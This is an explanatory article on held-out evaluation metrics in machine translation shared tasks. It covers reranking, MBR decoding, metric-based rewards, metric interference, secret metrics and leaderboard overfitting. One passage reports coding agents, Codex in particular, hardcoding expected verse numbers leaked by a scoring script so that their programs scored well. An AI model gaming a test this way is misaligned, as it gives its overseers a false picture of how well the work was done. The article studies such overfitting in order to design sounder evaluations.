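# Held-out evaluation metrics in shared tasks, and whether metrics can be made independent of one another

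## What is a held-out metric, and how does a metric get into a system?

A shared task is a research competition in which organisers set a problem, supply data and choose one evaluation for all the systems that teams submit. Machine translation researchers have held one nearly every year since 2006 at WMT, which began as a workshop and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports 96 submissions from 36 teams, to which the organisers added 24 systems, mostly large language models (LLMs) and online translation services. For the next edition, WMT (2026) released unseen test documents on 18 June, gave teams until 2 July to return their translations, and planned to have people evaluate nearly every system.

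Human evaluation is too slow and expensive to repeat every time a team changes its translation system. To check whether a change helped, the team instead runs an automatic metric, a program that takes a translation, usually with the source text or a human reference translation, and returns a number.

The oldest metrics still in common use are lexical. BLEU, from 2002, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF, from 2015, does much the same with short runs of characters. Learned metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings, so a good paraphrase can score well even if it shares few words with the reference. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), learned metrics often agree with human judgement better than lexical metrics do, but generalise poorly to languages and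 kinds of text missing from their training data. Quality estimation (QE) metrics, of which CometKiwi is the best known, score a translation without a reference. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a translation or pick the better of two.

When a system translates a new text, no reference exists yet. The system can still use a QE metric or an LLM judge, which need no reference, on the same text that the organisers will evaluate. It can use BLEU there only with a trick described below.

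All these metrics stand in for human judgement, so they are themselves evaluated against it. The metrics task that runs beside the translation task ranks metrics by how well their scores correlate with those of human annotators, who mark the errors in a passage and give it an overall score (WMT, 2026). *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) lists results from that task for eight translation directions, averaging one measure of agreement for single passages and another for whole systems. The best LLM judges reach about 0.83, compared with 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for the learned metric COMET-22 and 0.575 for the QE metric CometKiwi-22. However, a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.697, below chrF. The order also changes from year to year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) still found reference-based metrics ahead of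 LLMs on single passages, though the LLMs were strong at ranking whole systems.

Human scores are far from exact themselves. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points. Averaging over many passages and annotators removes much of that variation. Human evaluation also has the advantage that hardly any team can afford to have annotators choose among eight drafts of every document it translates, whereas a team can run a metric as often as it likes for almost nothing.

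### Hidden data and hidden metrics

Organisers of shared tasks have long hidden the test data to protect the evaluation. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), the report on a competition in translating Arabic dialects, describes a typical arrangement. Teams first received training and development data. The organisers then released test sentences without their reference translations and allowed about ten days for submissions. They did not hide the metrics, a variant of BLEU and a variant of chrF, and teams could see their scores for each dialect when they submitted.

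Each score reported on hidden test data reveals a little about that data, so a developer who keeps whatever changes raise the score can overfit to unseen test items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, limits this by showing competitors a running score on a public portion of the test set and keeping their score on a private portion secret until the end. The same paper mentions the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition whose organisers acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported some 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks.

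*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) shows both what hidden data is good for and how easily one can misread it. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had to work out from an error-ridden speech-recognition transcript which verses of the Quran the speaker recited, and divide the transcript by verse. Each agent worked alone in a loop, changing its program, running a fixed scoring script and keeping the change if the error fell. An empty program had an error of 2.0.

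In the first round, the agents optimised on the same 258 recordings that determined their final score. Codex had an average error of 0.0071, compared with 0.0783 for Claude Code, but each of the three Codex programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code. One had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its correct answer. The scoring script made it easy to hardcode answers because it printed the expected verse whenever a program missed it.

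For the second round the researchers let the agents optimise on 151 recordings and kept 107 hidden. The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared, but this can't be credited to the hidden recordings alone, because the researchers also stopped printing the expected answers, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. Scores on the visible and hidden recordings still differed. One Codex run had an error of 0.0451 on the visible recordings and 0.5882 on the hidden ones. Most of that increase came from a single mistake. The hidden set held only two recordings that were not recitation, and the program failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to the error. Without that mistake the hidden error is 0.0882, about double the visible one. Another Codex run is better evidence of overfitting, because its error rose from 0.0075 to 0.0869 without a mistake of that kind. The best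 Claude Code run went from 0.0441 to 0.0796, so the second Codex run's error was about a sixth of Claude Code's on the visible recordings but slightly higher on the hidden ones.

Even in the second round, though, the same script scored both visible and hidden rows. It used only transcripts, so it could not measure pronunciation, which matters a great deal in Quranic recitation. No number of hidden transcripts would have exposed a system that ignored pronunciation. Hidden data prevents memorised answers from raising a score, but a system that has learned which features the scorer rewards can still use them to raise its score on new examples.

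Suppose a learned translation metric scores formal wording two points too high. A team that uses this metric to pick its outputs will end up with more formal wording in every new document, so its scores will be inflated as reliably on the hidden test set as on the development set. A second metric without this bias would reveal the problem.

A held-out metric is one that the organisers keep for the final evaluation and that participants either may not use or do not know. Development metrics are those that participants may freely use while building, tuning and running their systems. Holding out a metric is separate from hiding the test data. AlexandriaX had hidden data and public metrics, as do most shared tasks with automatic scoring. A competition could also score a well-known test set with an undisclosed metric, but the danger then would be that systems had memorised the reference translations.

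### Choosing among candidates

A metric influences a system most directly when it selects the output. In reranking, the system produces several candidate translations of the same text, a metric scores them, and the system submits the one with the highest score.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from the University of Amsterdam. A language model translates a document and then revises its translation seven times, producing eight candidates. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compares every pair of candidates twice, once in each order, because such judges often reverse their verdict when the order changes. A candidate gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and the one with the highest total is selected. The team did this with two generating models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4,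 and then had the judge choose between the two winners. The whole process took 142 judge calls per document.

The older version of the method, called best-of-N, gives each candidate a separate score from a QE metric such as CometKiwi or MetricX. Wu and colleagues compared the two versions on translations that humans had scored at WMT25. With eight translations of each source text, the best QE metric had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. The translation it scored highest was also the humans' top choice only slightly more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. The Gemini judge's correlations were 0.22 and 0.31. The QE metrics may have done poorly partly because several of the 2025 systems had already used such metrics to pick their output, which left little for the metrics to distinguish. An LLM judge that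 picks the output has the same role that CometKiwi had, so evaluating the Amsterdam translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash would mean scoring them with the same model that selected them.

Selecting the top-scoring candidate inflates its score even when the metric has no systematic quirk. Suppose that all eight candidates are equally good and that the metric's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring candidate will then score, on average, 1.4 points above the mean of the eight, even though it is no better than the others. With twenty candidates, the figure is nearly 1.9. In practice, candidates differ in quality and a reasonable metric picks up some of the difference, so the gain in score combines real improvement with lucky error. Scores from the metric used for selection can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

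Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is the trick by which a metric that needs a reference can also select the output. It uses the system's own candidates as substitute references, and keeps the candidate that is most similar to them on average. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, write the rule as

h* = argmax over hᵢ of (1/|Y|) Σⱼ u(hᵢ, yⱼ)

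Here the hᵢ are the candidates, Y is the set of substitute references yⱼ, and u is the metric, called the utility function in this role. The rationale is that a system's mistakes tend to differ from sample to sample while its correct renderings recur, so the candidate closest to all the others is probably sound.

In an example small enough to work by hand, a system has to translate the French sentence "Le train est arrivé en retard à cause de la neige" and samples three candidate translations. The similarity scores are invented.

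| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train came late because of the snow. | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B: The train arrived late because of the snow. | 0.80 | – | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| C: Snow made the trains late. | 0.60 | 0.66 | – | 0.63 |

Candidate B wins with an average of (0.80 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.73. The table omits each candidate's comparison with itself, which would always score 1.00 and would not change the order. Candidate C, which wrongly refers to several trains instead of one, comes last, as it should.

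Now suppose the metric has a quirk that adds 0.12 to the score of any candidate under six words. Only C is that short, so its two scores rise to 0.72 and 0.78 and its average to 0.75. The system then submits C, which contains the mistake.

More samples would not have helped. We can write each score as u(hᵢ, yⱼ) = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ, where qᵢ is the candidate's real quality, bᵢ is the metric's bias from some irrelevant feature of that candidate, and eᵢⱼ is the error peculiar to one comparison. Averaging over many references shrinks eᵢⱼ towards zero but leaves qᵢ and bᵢ unchanged, so the rule picks the candidate with the largest qᵢ + bᵢ. This agrees with the results of Soetedjo and colleagues, who raised the number of substitute references from 4 to 256. Scores generally rose on all their metrics, but the metric used for selection kept its advantage.

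The paper also gives a real example in which MBR chose a worse translation. The English source says that a committee decided to postpone a meeting. The system's ordinary output scored 52.8 on chrF, and MBR with chrF as the utility function found a candidate that scored 54.2. But that candidate uses "postponieren" where the reference has the normal German verb "verschieben". COMET fell from 77.3 to 76.3 and BLEURT from 56.5 to 56.4. One sentence proves little, and the drop in BLEURT is tiny, but the example illustrates how a system can improve on the metric it uses to choose translations while its output becomes worse to read.

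MBR decoding takes a lot of computation. With 256 candidates and 256 references, one sentence needs 65,536 comparisons. But the method is popular, and Kocmi and colleagues report that eleven teams at WMT25 used it and that nine mentioned quality estimation separately.

### Shaping the model itself

A metric can also influence how a system is trained, without being used when the system translates. The mildest way is filtering. Translation models learn from parallel text (text paired with its translation), and collections from the web contain many bad pairs. A team scores every pair with a QE metric and trains on the best ones. At WMT25, fifteen submissions reported elaborate filtering of this sort, typically with CometKiwi or an LLM judge.

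Filtering removes bad translations, but it also chooses among acceptable ones. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) selected the best 80,000 pairs from a pool of 10 million according to each of three QE metrics, and the three selections hardly overlapped. They conclude that each metric probably selects for different qualities. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because 80,000 pairs are less than one per cent of the pool, and with so small a share selected, even two noisy measurements of the same quality would often disagree. Whatever the reason for the small overlap, a model trained on the filtered data learns to translate from the pairs selected with that metric.

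Preference training has a stronger effect on the model. The model receives pairs of outputs, one labeled "better", and training raises the probability of that output relative to the other. The labels originally came from people. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* include a method called Direct Quality Optimization, which uses a QE model in place of human preferences. Its developers checked the resulting gains with human evaluation as well as automatic metrics. Without the human evaluation, readers would have had trouble telling whether the translations had improved or the system had just learned to produce outputs that the QE model scores highly.

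In reinforcement learning, the metric becomes the reward. It scores the model's translations, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists a combination of rewards, including the QE version of MetricX-24, the lexical metric chrF and a general reward model for skills such as reasoning and following instructions. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes combining the learned metric XCOMET-XXL with scores from an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3. The developers added a third reward for correct terminology because XCOMET may give too little weight to specialist terms. They also saw the model produce repetitive text late in this training. Combining rewards makes it harder for the model to score well by exploiting a weakness in any one of them, but it also leaves fewer metrics for independent evaluation.

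*ExTrans* (2025) shows how easily the same metric can be used for both training and evaluation. The researchers trained a translation model with CometKiwi as one of its rewards and also reported CometKiwi scores. When they removed that reward, the CometKiwi score fell from 74.23 to 60.32, which they took as support for their choice of rewards. The drop shows that training on CometKiwi raises CometKiwi scores, but another measure is needed to tell whether the translations improved by a comparable amount.

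A metric enters a system least visibly when a team uses it to choose between versions. Every team trains its model with different settings, saves it at different stages, tries a handful of prompts and keeps whatever scores best on the development data. The metric determines which version the team keeps, even if it plays no part in training. When a metric ranks twenty versions, part of the winner's lead comes from the metric's errors, so the earlier arithmetic applies here too. The Hunyuan team wrote that it needed an evaluation method "both to measure progress and to guide model development". It built an LLM judge, TransRubric, for this purpose and made it the main metric in its own comparison with rival systems. It also reported scores from a second LLM judge. Hy-MT3's largest version scored highest on both among the models that answer without a reasoning phase.

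Competition rules can encourage the same kind of choice. At WMT25, submissions appeared anonymously on a leaderboard before the deadline, and teams then had a week to name one of their entries as the primary submission. The 36 teams made 96 submissions, so many had more than one to choose from. It is unknown how many based their choice on the leaderboard.

### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues call what these routes have in common metric interference, and define it as follows. An ordinary evaluation computes

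q = M(x, h(x), r)

where x is the source text, h(x) is the system's output, r is the reference, M is the metric and q is the resulting estimate of quality. Some metrics do without x or without r. Interference is present when a metric has had a hand in the output:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The new term M′ is the interfering metric. When M′ and M are the same, the text is scored with a metric that helped produce it, so q does not mean the same thing as it does for a system that never used the metric.

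The interference is direct when a system uses the metric to choose among outputs at test time, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric has influenced the model's weights θ, so that the output becomes h(x; θ(M′)). Filtering, preference training and reinforcement learning are all indirect, as is choosing between model versions, although Pombal and colleagues do not discuss that last case. They expected direct interference to damage an evaluation more, and in their experiments MBR decoding did distort scores more than filtering. This may be because a reranker applies the metric to every test sentence and can exploit any error it makes there, while a trained model can carry over only errors regular enough to learn. But filtering is a mild form of indirect interference. Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which optimizes the model against the metric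 for thousands of steps, so their result does not show how its effect would compare.

The definition depends heavily on M′ being different from M. Teams that know about the problem commonly tune with one metric and report another. Pombal and colleagues point out that this works only if the two metrics have no reason to agree except that both track human judgement. They doubt that this holds in translation, where most learned metrics come from similar training data and similar neural networks. If two metrics both overrate formal wording, a system tuned on one will also score better on the other, and a reader who takes the second score as independent confirmation will be wrong. Keeping the final metric secret doesn't prevent this, because every team may still have tuned on a similar one.

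Organisers may even supply scores from a related metric themselves. For WMT25, they computed CometKiwi-22 scores for the parallel training corpora they recommended, and published the scores so that teams could filter the data more easily. This was useful, particularly to small teams without the computing power to score huge corpora themselves. Later that summer, the automatic procedure that picked systems for human evaluation included CometKiwi-XL, a larger model from the same family. A team could therefore drop the low-scoring data, train in the ordinary way, and submit a system whose training data had been filtered with a metric (M′) related to one used to evaluate it (M). The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of a more direct form of this problem, that automatic scores might favour systems that used reranking or MBR decoding, but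 the warning did not mention filtered training data.

Interference can also come from building on another team's model. For the 2026 task, WMT suggested that teams build on the previous year's open systems, and offered a tutorial for fine-tuning Hunyuan, the strongest of them. Tencent had used XCOMET-XXL as a reward in reinforcement learning for its Hunyuan-MT models. A team that starts from such weights may inherit the effects of that reward, yet could truthfully state in its system description that it never ran XCOMET.

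## How could a shared task divide its metrics, and could the rule be enforced?

In the journal version of their paper, Pombal and colleagues propose that organisers sort metrics into disjoint groups, some for teams to use during development and others for the final evaluation. Ideally the two groups would be "orthogonal", so that tuning on one would raise scores on the other only by improving the translations. They describe the proposal in a few sentences and don't specify who would choose the groups, whether teams would know which metrics were held out, or how organisers would catch a team that used one anyway. Organisers could settle these details in several ways, and what they would have to check depends on which they choose.

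| Rule | What organisers publish | What teams may not do | What organisers must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different metric | General advice | Offer the metric they optimised as evidence of quality | Which metric each team optimised |
| Named lists | Both lists of metrics | Use anything on the held-out list | Each team's use of the listed metrics, in training as well as output |
| Split by family | The families and their division | Use any relative of a held-out metric | The ancestry of every metric a team used |
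| Secret metrics | The development metrics and a date for revealing the rest | Obtain the secret metrics from insiders | That nobody who knows them competes or talks |
| Yearly rotation | Last year's held-out metrics, now free to use | Use this year's | As for lists or secret metrics, and that the new metric is good enough |
| Disclosure | Each team's declaration of the metrics it used | Leave a metric out | That the declarations are complete |

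### Publishing the division

The usual advice is already to evaluate a system with a different metric from the one it was optimised for. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), a study of how far metric scores must differ before people notice, warns against evaluating a system with the metric that guided its MBR decoding or filtered its training data, and against using judges built on the same language model as the system. It mainly recommends evaluating with CometKiwi-22 and at least one metric of another type, such as BLEURT-20. On 6,530 pairs of translation systems, CometKiwi-22 ranked the two systems in the same order as human judges 81.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for BLEURT-20 and 70.3% for BLEU.

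These recommendations are hard to follow together, because the most accurate metric is also the one that teams most want for filtering and reranking. Researchers writing a paper can manage the problem, since they know what they optimised and can report a different metric. A shared task, however, has to score everybody the same way. If one team reranked with CometKiwi and another with MetricX, scoring with either metric would favour the team that had used it, so organisers have to restrict which metrics teams can use before they start work.

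Organisers could publish a list of permitted metrics and a list of forbidden ones, so that teams would know exactly what the rule was. But a dishonest team would then also know what to aim at, and an honest team could come close to using a forbidden metric by using a related one that was permitted. Organisers would also have to define "use" to include choosing between model versions.

Holding out whole families of metrics would keep teams from using close relatives of a held-out metric, but translation has few families to divide. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* notes that most of the best performers in the 2023 metrics task either built on the COMET framework, were not public or relied on proprietary language models. If organisers held out the COMET family, teams would lose most of the good free tools. If teams kept COMET, organisers would have to evaluate mainly with proprietary judges or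 much weaker lexical metrics. Metrics in different families also share training data, so the families are not fully separate.

*The ENCODE Imputation Challenge*, a report on a competition in predicting missing genomic measurements, advises organisers to pick metrics that overlap as little as possible, and to test the overlap before the competition by scoring a simple baseline. This test would expose two metrics that are nearly the same, but a single baseline would reveal little about how the metrics respond when forty teams start optimising for them.

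### Keeping the metrics secret

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists secrecy among the ways to stop people from gaming a measure, along with randomisation, using several measures and choosing the measure afterwards. Manheim gives the example of academic tenure, where candidates can distort the measures less if they don't know which ones a committee will use. Biology competitions have also tried keeping their measures secret.

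In the sbv IMPROVER Microbiomics Challenge, teams had to work out from DNA sequences which bacteria a sample contained and in what proportions. Poussin, Khachatryan and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourced benchmarking of taxonomic metagenome profilers*, report that an independent panel approved the scoring before the challenge closed. The organisers revealed it only after they had scored the entries, so that teams could not optimise for it. One metric measured whether a team had found the right organisms, and two measured how well it had estimated their abundance. Each entry received 171 scores, because the three metrics were applied to 19 samples at three levels of classification. Only seven teams entered, too few to show whether secrecy changed anyone's behaviour. The metrics were also conventional enough that a well-read team might have guessed them. Guessing would be easier still in translation,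 where few metrics are good enough to be likely choices.

The DREAM Single-Cell Transcriptomics Challenge of 2018 used secret metrics because it could not hide the answers, which an earlier study had published along with the data. Teams had to place 1,297 cells among 3,039 locations in a fruit-fly embryo, using measurements of 60, 40 or 20 genes. *Gene selection for optimal prediction of cell position in tissues* (Tanevski, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers devised three undisclosed scores. They also forbade teams to use one public dataset when choosing genes. Teams could still have five trial submissions scored before their final entry, which gave them some information about the secret metrics.

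*Machine Learning Approaches Identify Genes Containing Spatial Information From Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data* (Loher and Karathanasis, 2021) describes how two participants worked without the formulas. They invented a "blind metric", the average distance between their ten guesses for a cell and its most likely location, and used it to choose between two methods for each part of the challenge. They came 10th, 6th and 4th among about 40 teams. Secrecy did not stop them from optimising a metric, but they had to decide for themselves what a good answer was. This is useful if teams reach different decisions. In translation, most teams would probably fall back on CometKiwi or a popular LLM judge, and the problem of related metrics would return.

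The secret scores also did not fully make up for the public answers. After the challenge, the organisers had the ten best teams repeat the task under cross-validation, where a method has to predict cells it did not learn from. The top rankings for 60 and 40 genes changed little. For 20 genes, the original contest had a clear winner, but under cross-validation no team was significantly better than the others. The winner may have fitted the published answers, or its lead may have been partly luck.

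The 2025 TA1C competition asked teams to detect clickbait and to write "spoilers" that supply the information a clickbait post withholds. During the development phase, the server scored spoilers only with BLEU, because of a technical limit rather than a decision to hold out the other metrics. One of the organisers explained in *Dev data released and open for submissions!* (luischir, 2025) that BLEU was the only metric available in the scoring environment, and promised to add the others when the phase was over. On the day that teams were due to receive the test data, the same organiser released BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore scores for every development submission (*Development phase results*, luischir, 2025). Teams therefore saw how they had done on all three metrics before they submitted their final entries.

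### What organisers can check

Organisers have the best chance of enforcing a ban on using metrics to choose the output, because they can ask for the system instead of its answers and run it themselves. In the competition reported in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), on detecting false statements by language models, teams wrote their systems into a notebook template, and the organisers ran the notebooks on test sets that no participant had seen. If a notebook contained a reranker, the organisers could find it. A translation task could copy this, but organisers would need the hardware to run dozens of large models, and they would have to exclude or make special arrangements for systems that call a commercial model over the internet.

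Running a system reveals much less about its training. A model's weights carry no record of the scores that shaped them, and a metric can reach those weights in ways that the team itself doesn't know about:

- A pretrained model may come from a developer who used the held-out metric as a reward, as in the Hunyuan case above.
- A public corpus may have gone through a QE filter before the team downloaded it. The people who distribute the corpus may not say which filter they used.
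- A teacher model, whose translations a smaller model learns to imitate, may have habits that some metric rewarded. The student can pick up these habits without anyone on the team running the metric. If the teacher is a commercial model, its developer may never have published the rewards.

A ban covering all of these would disqualify a large share of entries and favour the teams that had investigated their materials least. Pombal and colleagues also point out that a clean version of an affected model may not exist or may be too hard to obtain. Organisers could more realistically ban specific acts after a given date, such as scoring candidate outputs with a held-out metric, training on its scores or comparing model versions with it. Under such a rule, "held-out" would mean that no team had deliberately optimised for the metric during the competition, although the metric could still have influenced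 the systems.

Even this narrower rule depends on evidence about the development process. *The ENCODE Imputation Challenge* recommends that teams submit code that can reproduce their training. To save work, organisers could inspect only the likely winners' code. The organisers of a Kaggle competition on muscle ultrasound asked the five top-placed teams for code after the competition closed (Kooklan, 2026, *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*). Organisers could find a forbidden filter or reward in the training code, but they would not see abandoned experiments there. A team that had ranked twenty versions with a forbidden metric could therefore submit the same code as a team that had picked the same version honestly.

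Requiring disclosure is less demanding, because a team can use any metric as long as it says so. *Cell‐to‐cell and type‐to‐type heterogeneity of signaling networks* describes another DREAM challenge, on signalling in breast cancer cells, in which teams had to provide a public summary of their method and open-source code to take part. The organisers collected further details by questionnaire. In a similar questionnaire, the organisers of a translation task could ask which metrics teams used to filter data, to provide rewards, and to choose among versions or outputs, and which models supplied the starting weights or the training translations. They would have to accept "unknown" as an answer.

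Voluntary reporting has a poor record. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published evaluation results for AI models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a generation or prompt setting. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported results, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. A developer can look up a prompt setting in a minute, but may need days to reconstruct the history of every metric behind a model. Shared-task organisers, however, can refuse to rank a team that leaves the form blank. They would still depend on the team's honesty, but a false declaration clearly breaks the rules, and an honest one shows readers which scores to distrust.

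### Is it fair to hide the metric?

Many researchers would object to secret metrics. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of people who work on language technology. Of the 167 respondents who knew what a shared task was, 85% strongly agreed that organisers should clearly state the evaluation metrics from the announcement of the task. Six disagreed, none of them strongly. In biology, *Ten Simple Rules for a Community Computational Challenge* similarly advises assessors to publish their metrics early, refine them with the community's help and make the scoring software freely available.

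Some respondents explained that teams need the metrics to run their own tests and check the format of their submissions. Publishing the metrics in advance also prevents organisers from looking at the results and then picking the metric that favours a friend. It also lets specialists object to a metric before it is used. If a secret learned metric handles Icelandic badly, nobody outside the organising committee can point this out until it has been used to rank the Icelandic systems.

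The survey also contains evidence against releasing the metrics. Some comments warned that doing so could lead to overfitting, and 66% of respondents said they tended to tune their systems to the metrics rather than to the real application; 40% said they always did. Several defended this by saying that people enter shared tasks to do well.

The 85% figure is weaker evidence against held-out metrics than it seems. Respondents could say whether organisers should state the metrics at the outset, but had no option for stating some and holding back others. The survey also circulated through mailing lists and social media at a time when few translation teams could train against a learned metric. The answers show that participants want metrics announced in advance, but not whether they would support a rule designed to stop rivals from gaming the evaluation.

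Organisers can also publish the rules while keeping the held-out metric secret. They can announce at the start which qualities it is meant to measure, how much it will count and when they will reveal it. They can release the development metrics so that teams can test their files. To show that they did not choose the held-out metric after seeing the results, they can have an independent panel approve it beforehand, as sbv IMPROVER did. Alternatively, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the scoring program, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if they changed the program. After the deadline they release the program, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and recompute the scores.

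This answers the complaint about arbitrary scoring, but insiders remain a problem. About 60% of the survey's respondents leaned towards letting organisers enter their own systems. With secret metrics, organisers would know how systems would be scored and other teams wouldn't, so the organisers' systems would have to run unranked. So would any system entered by the people who built the secret metric. Secrecy may also do little for small teams. In the survey, 81% agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage, and such groups can protect themselves against an unknown metric by testing their systems on a dozen known ones.

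### Why a held-out metric wears out

A secret metric can become less useful as teams see more of its scores, much as hidden test data can, and teams can collect many scores. The *Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models as Explainable Metrics* (2023) received 1,048 submissions on its development set, 417 of them from one participant. The organisers limited submissions in the test phase, and two participants used up their allowance of about 50.

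Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 that repeated scoring can let someone raise their score on a test without getting better at the task. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a server reports the accuracy of each submission. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers, and each scores slightly above or below 50% by chance. They keep the sets that scored above 50%, reverse every answer in those that scored below, and take the majority answer to each question. The result will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on any other.

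Their remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most of the random submissions would then reveal almost nothing, and Blum and Hardt proved that the leading scores stay close to the systems' true performance even after very many submissions. Organisers also use cruder methods. DREAM9, a challenge in predicting the course of leukaemia, allowed one submission a week for twelve weeks. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis* explains that the challenge scored each week's entries on a different random three-quarters of its 100 test patients. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), on detecting propaganda in news articles, gave unlimited feedback on development data and none on test data.

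Limits on submissions work only if each team has one account. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes the organisers of ToothFairy2, a medical imaging challenge that counted only each team's latest submission. The organisers later found accounts with identical scores on many test cases. They contacted the account holders, received no reply and removed the duplicates.

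Kooklan measured this kind of overfitting in his own entry to the ultrasound competition, which came 69th among 690 teams. The public portion of the test set held 103 images and the private portion 206. Of 20 small corrections he made late in the competition, only 9 had an effect in the same direction on both portions, about what chance would give. A larger change, allowing for the true shape of the pixels, reduced the error by 0.029 on the public images and 0.037 on the private ones.

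However, both sets of images used the same scoring formula, so the private set could not show whether he had fitted the formula itself. He had partly done so, because his estimate of muscle fibre length moves uncertain measurements towards 93 mm, a fixed value he chose with the help of the public scores. He calls the result a "score-optimised estimator" for the competition's labels, not an anatomical measurement.

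The Ladder has the same limitation. It keeps a published score close to the score the same metric would give on unlimited new data, but both scores would still include the two-point bonus for formal wording from the earlier example.

A larger test set makes such a bias easier to find. Suppose a team submits its translations twice, the second time in a more formal version, and the difference in score has a standard deviation of ten points across passages. Over 100 passages, the average difference has a standard error of one point, so the team can barely detect a two-point bonus for formality. Over 1,000 passages, the standard error is about 0.3, and two submissions are enough to detect it. Organisers who want to protect a secret metric should therefore give no feedback from it before the deadline, however large their test set is.

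After the deadline, the organisers can publish the metric or keep it private. If they publish it, others can check the results, but next year's teams can run it as often as they like on their own data. WMT participants have already used GEMBA-ESA, a published prompt for LLM judges, as a training reward. If the organisers keep the metric private, it stays useful for longer, but nobody can verify the ranking, and each year's results still give teams some idea of what it scores highly.

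Organisers could rotate metrics, on the assumption that each one becomes less useful over time. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* recommends releasing test data in stages. Organisers first keep the data private, later use it in a challenge without the answers, and finally publish everything for training. Similarly, this year's held-out metric could become next year's development metric. But new metrics are harder to produce than new test data. Organisers can collect new documents every summer, while a new learned metric needs human ratings, and most metric developers train on the same public collections of ratings. If WMT replaced CometKiwi with a newer model trained on much the same ratings, a team that had spent the year optimising for CometKiwi would probably keep much of its advantage.

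## What would it mean for two metrics to be independent?

A new held-out metric is useful only if it doesn't repeat the errors of the metrics that teams have been optimising. Pombal and colleagues describe the ideal relationship between the two as orthogonal. In statistics, orthogonal variables have a correlation of zero, but two metrics that both measure translation quality well are bound to correlate, so zero correlation is the wrong thing for organisers to look for.

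### Why good metrics must agree

One can picture a correlation as the angle between two arrows, where a smaller angle means a stronger correlation. John D. Cook's *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) uses this picture to explain why two arrows close to a third must also be fairly close to each other. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so two metrics that each have a correlation of 0.9 with real quality can be at most 52 degrees apart, which means their correlation with each other is at least 0.62.

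The essay *when is correlation transitive* proves the general rule. If one metric correlates with quality at a and another at b, their correlation with each other, r₁₂, obeys

r₁₂ ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = b = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, as before. When a and b are equal, it simplifies to 2a² − 1, which is positive when a exceeds about 0.71. If organisers insisted on two metrics with zero correlation, they would therefore have to use at least one mediocre metric, whose correlation with quality was about 0.71 or less.

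Low correlations make more sense when the scores are meant to measure different things. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) evaluates peer reviews of scientific papers on four separate qualities, including how many real flaws a review finds and how constructive it is. If two of those scores nearly always agreed, one would be redundant. A held-out translation metric, by contrast, is meant to measure the same quality as the development metric but make different mistakes.

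### Holding quality fixed

The proof of the bound also shows what organisers should look for instead. Put quality Q and both metrics on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each metric then splits into a part that follows quality and a remainder that doesn't:

M₁ = aQ + √(1 − a²) R₁
M₂ = bQ + √(1 − b²) R₂

The remainders R₁ and R₂ are uncorrelated with Q, but they may correlate with each other. If p is that correlation, then

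r₁₂ = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) p

The lower bound is the extreme case p = −1, where the two metrics make exactly opposite errors. If p = 0, the metrics agree only because both follow quality, and their correlation is simply ab. This is what metric independence means in practice: the two metrics have no shared error once quality is accounted for. Solving for p gives

p = (r₁₂ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

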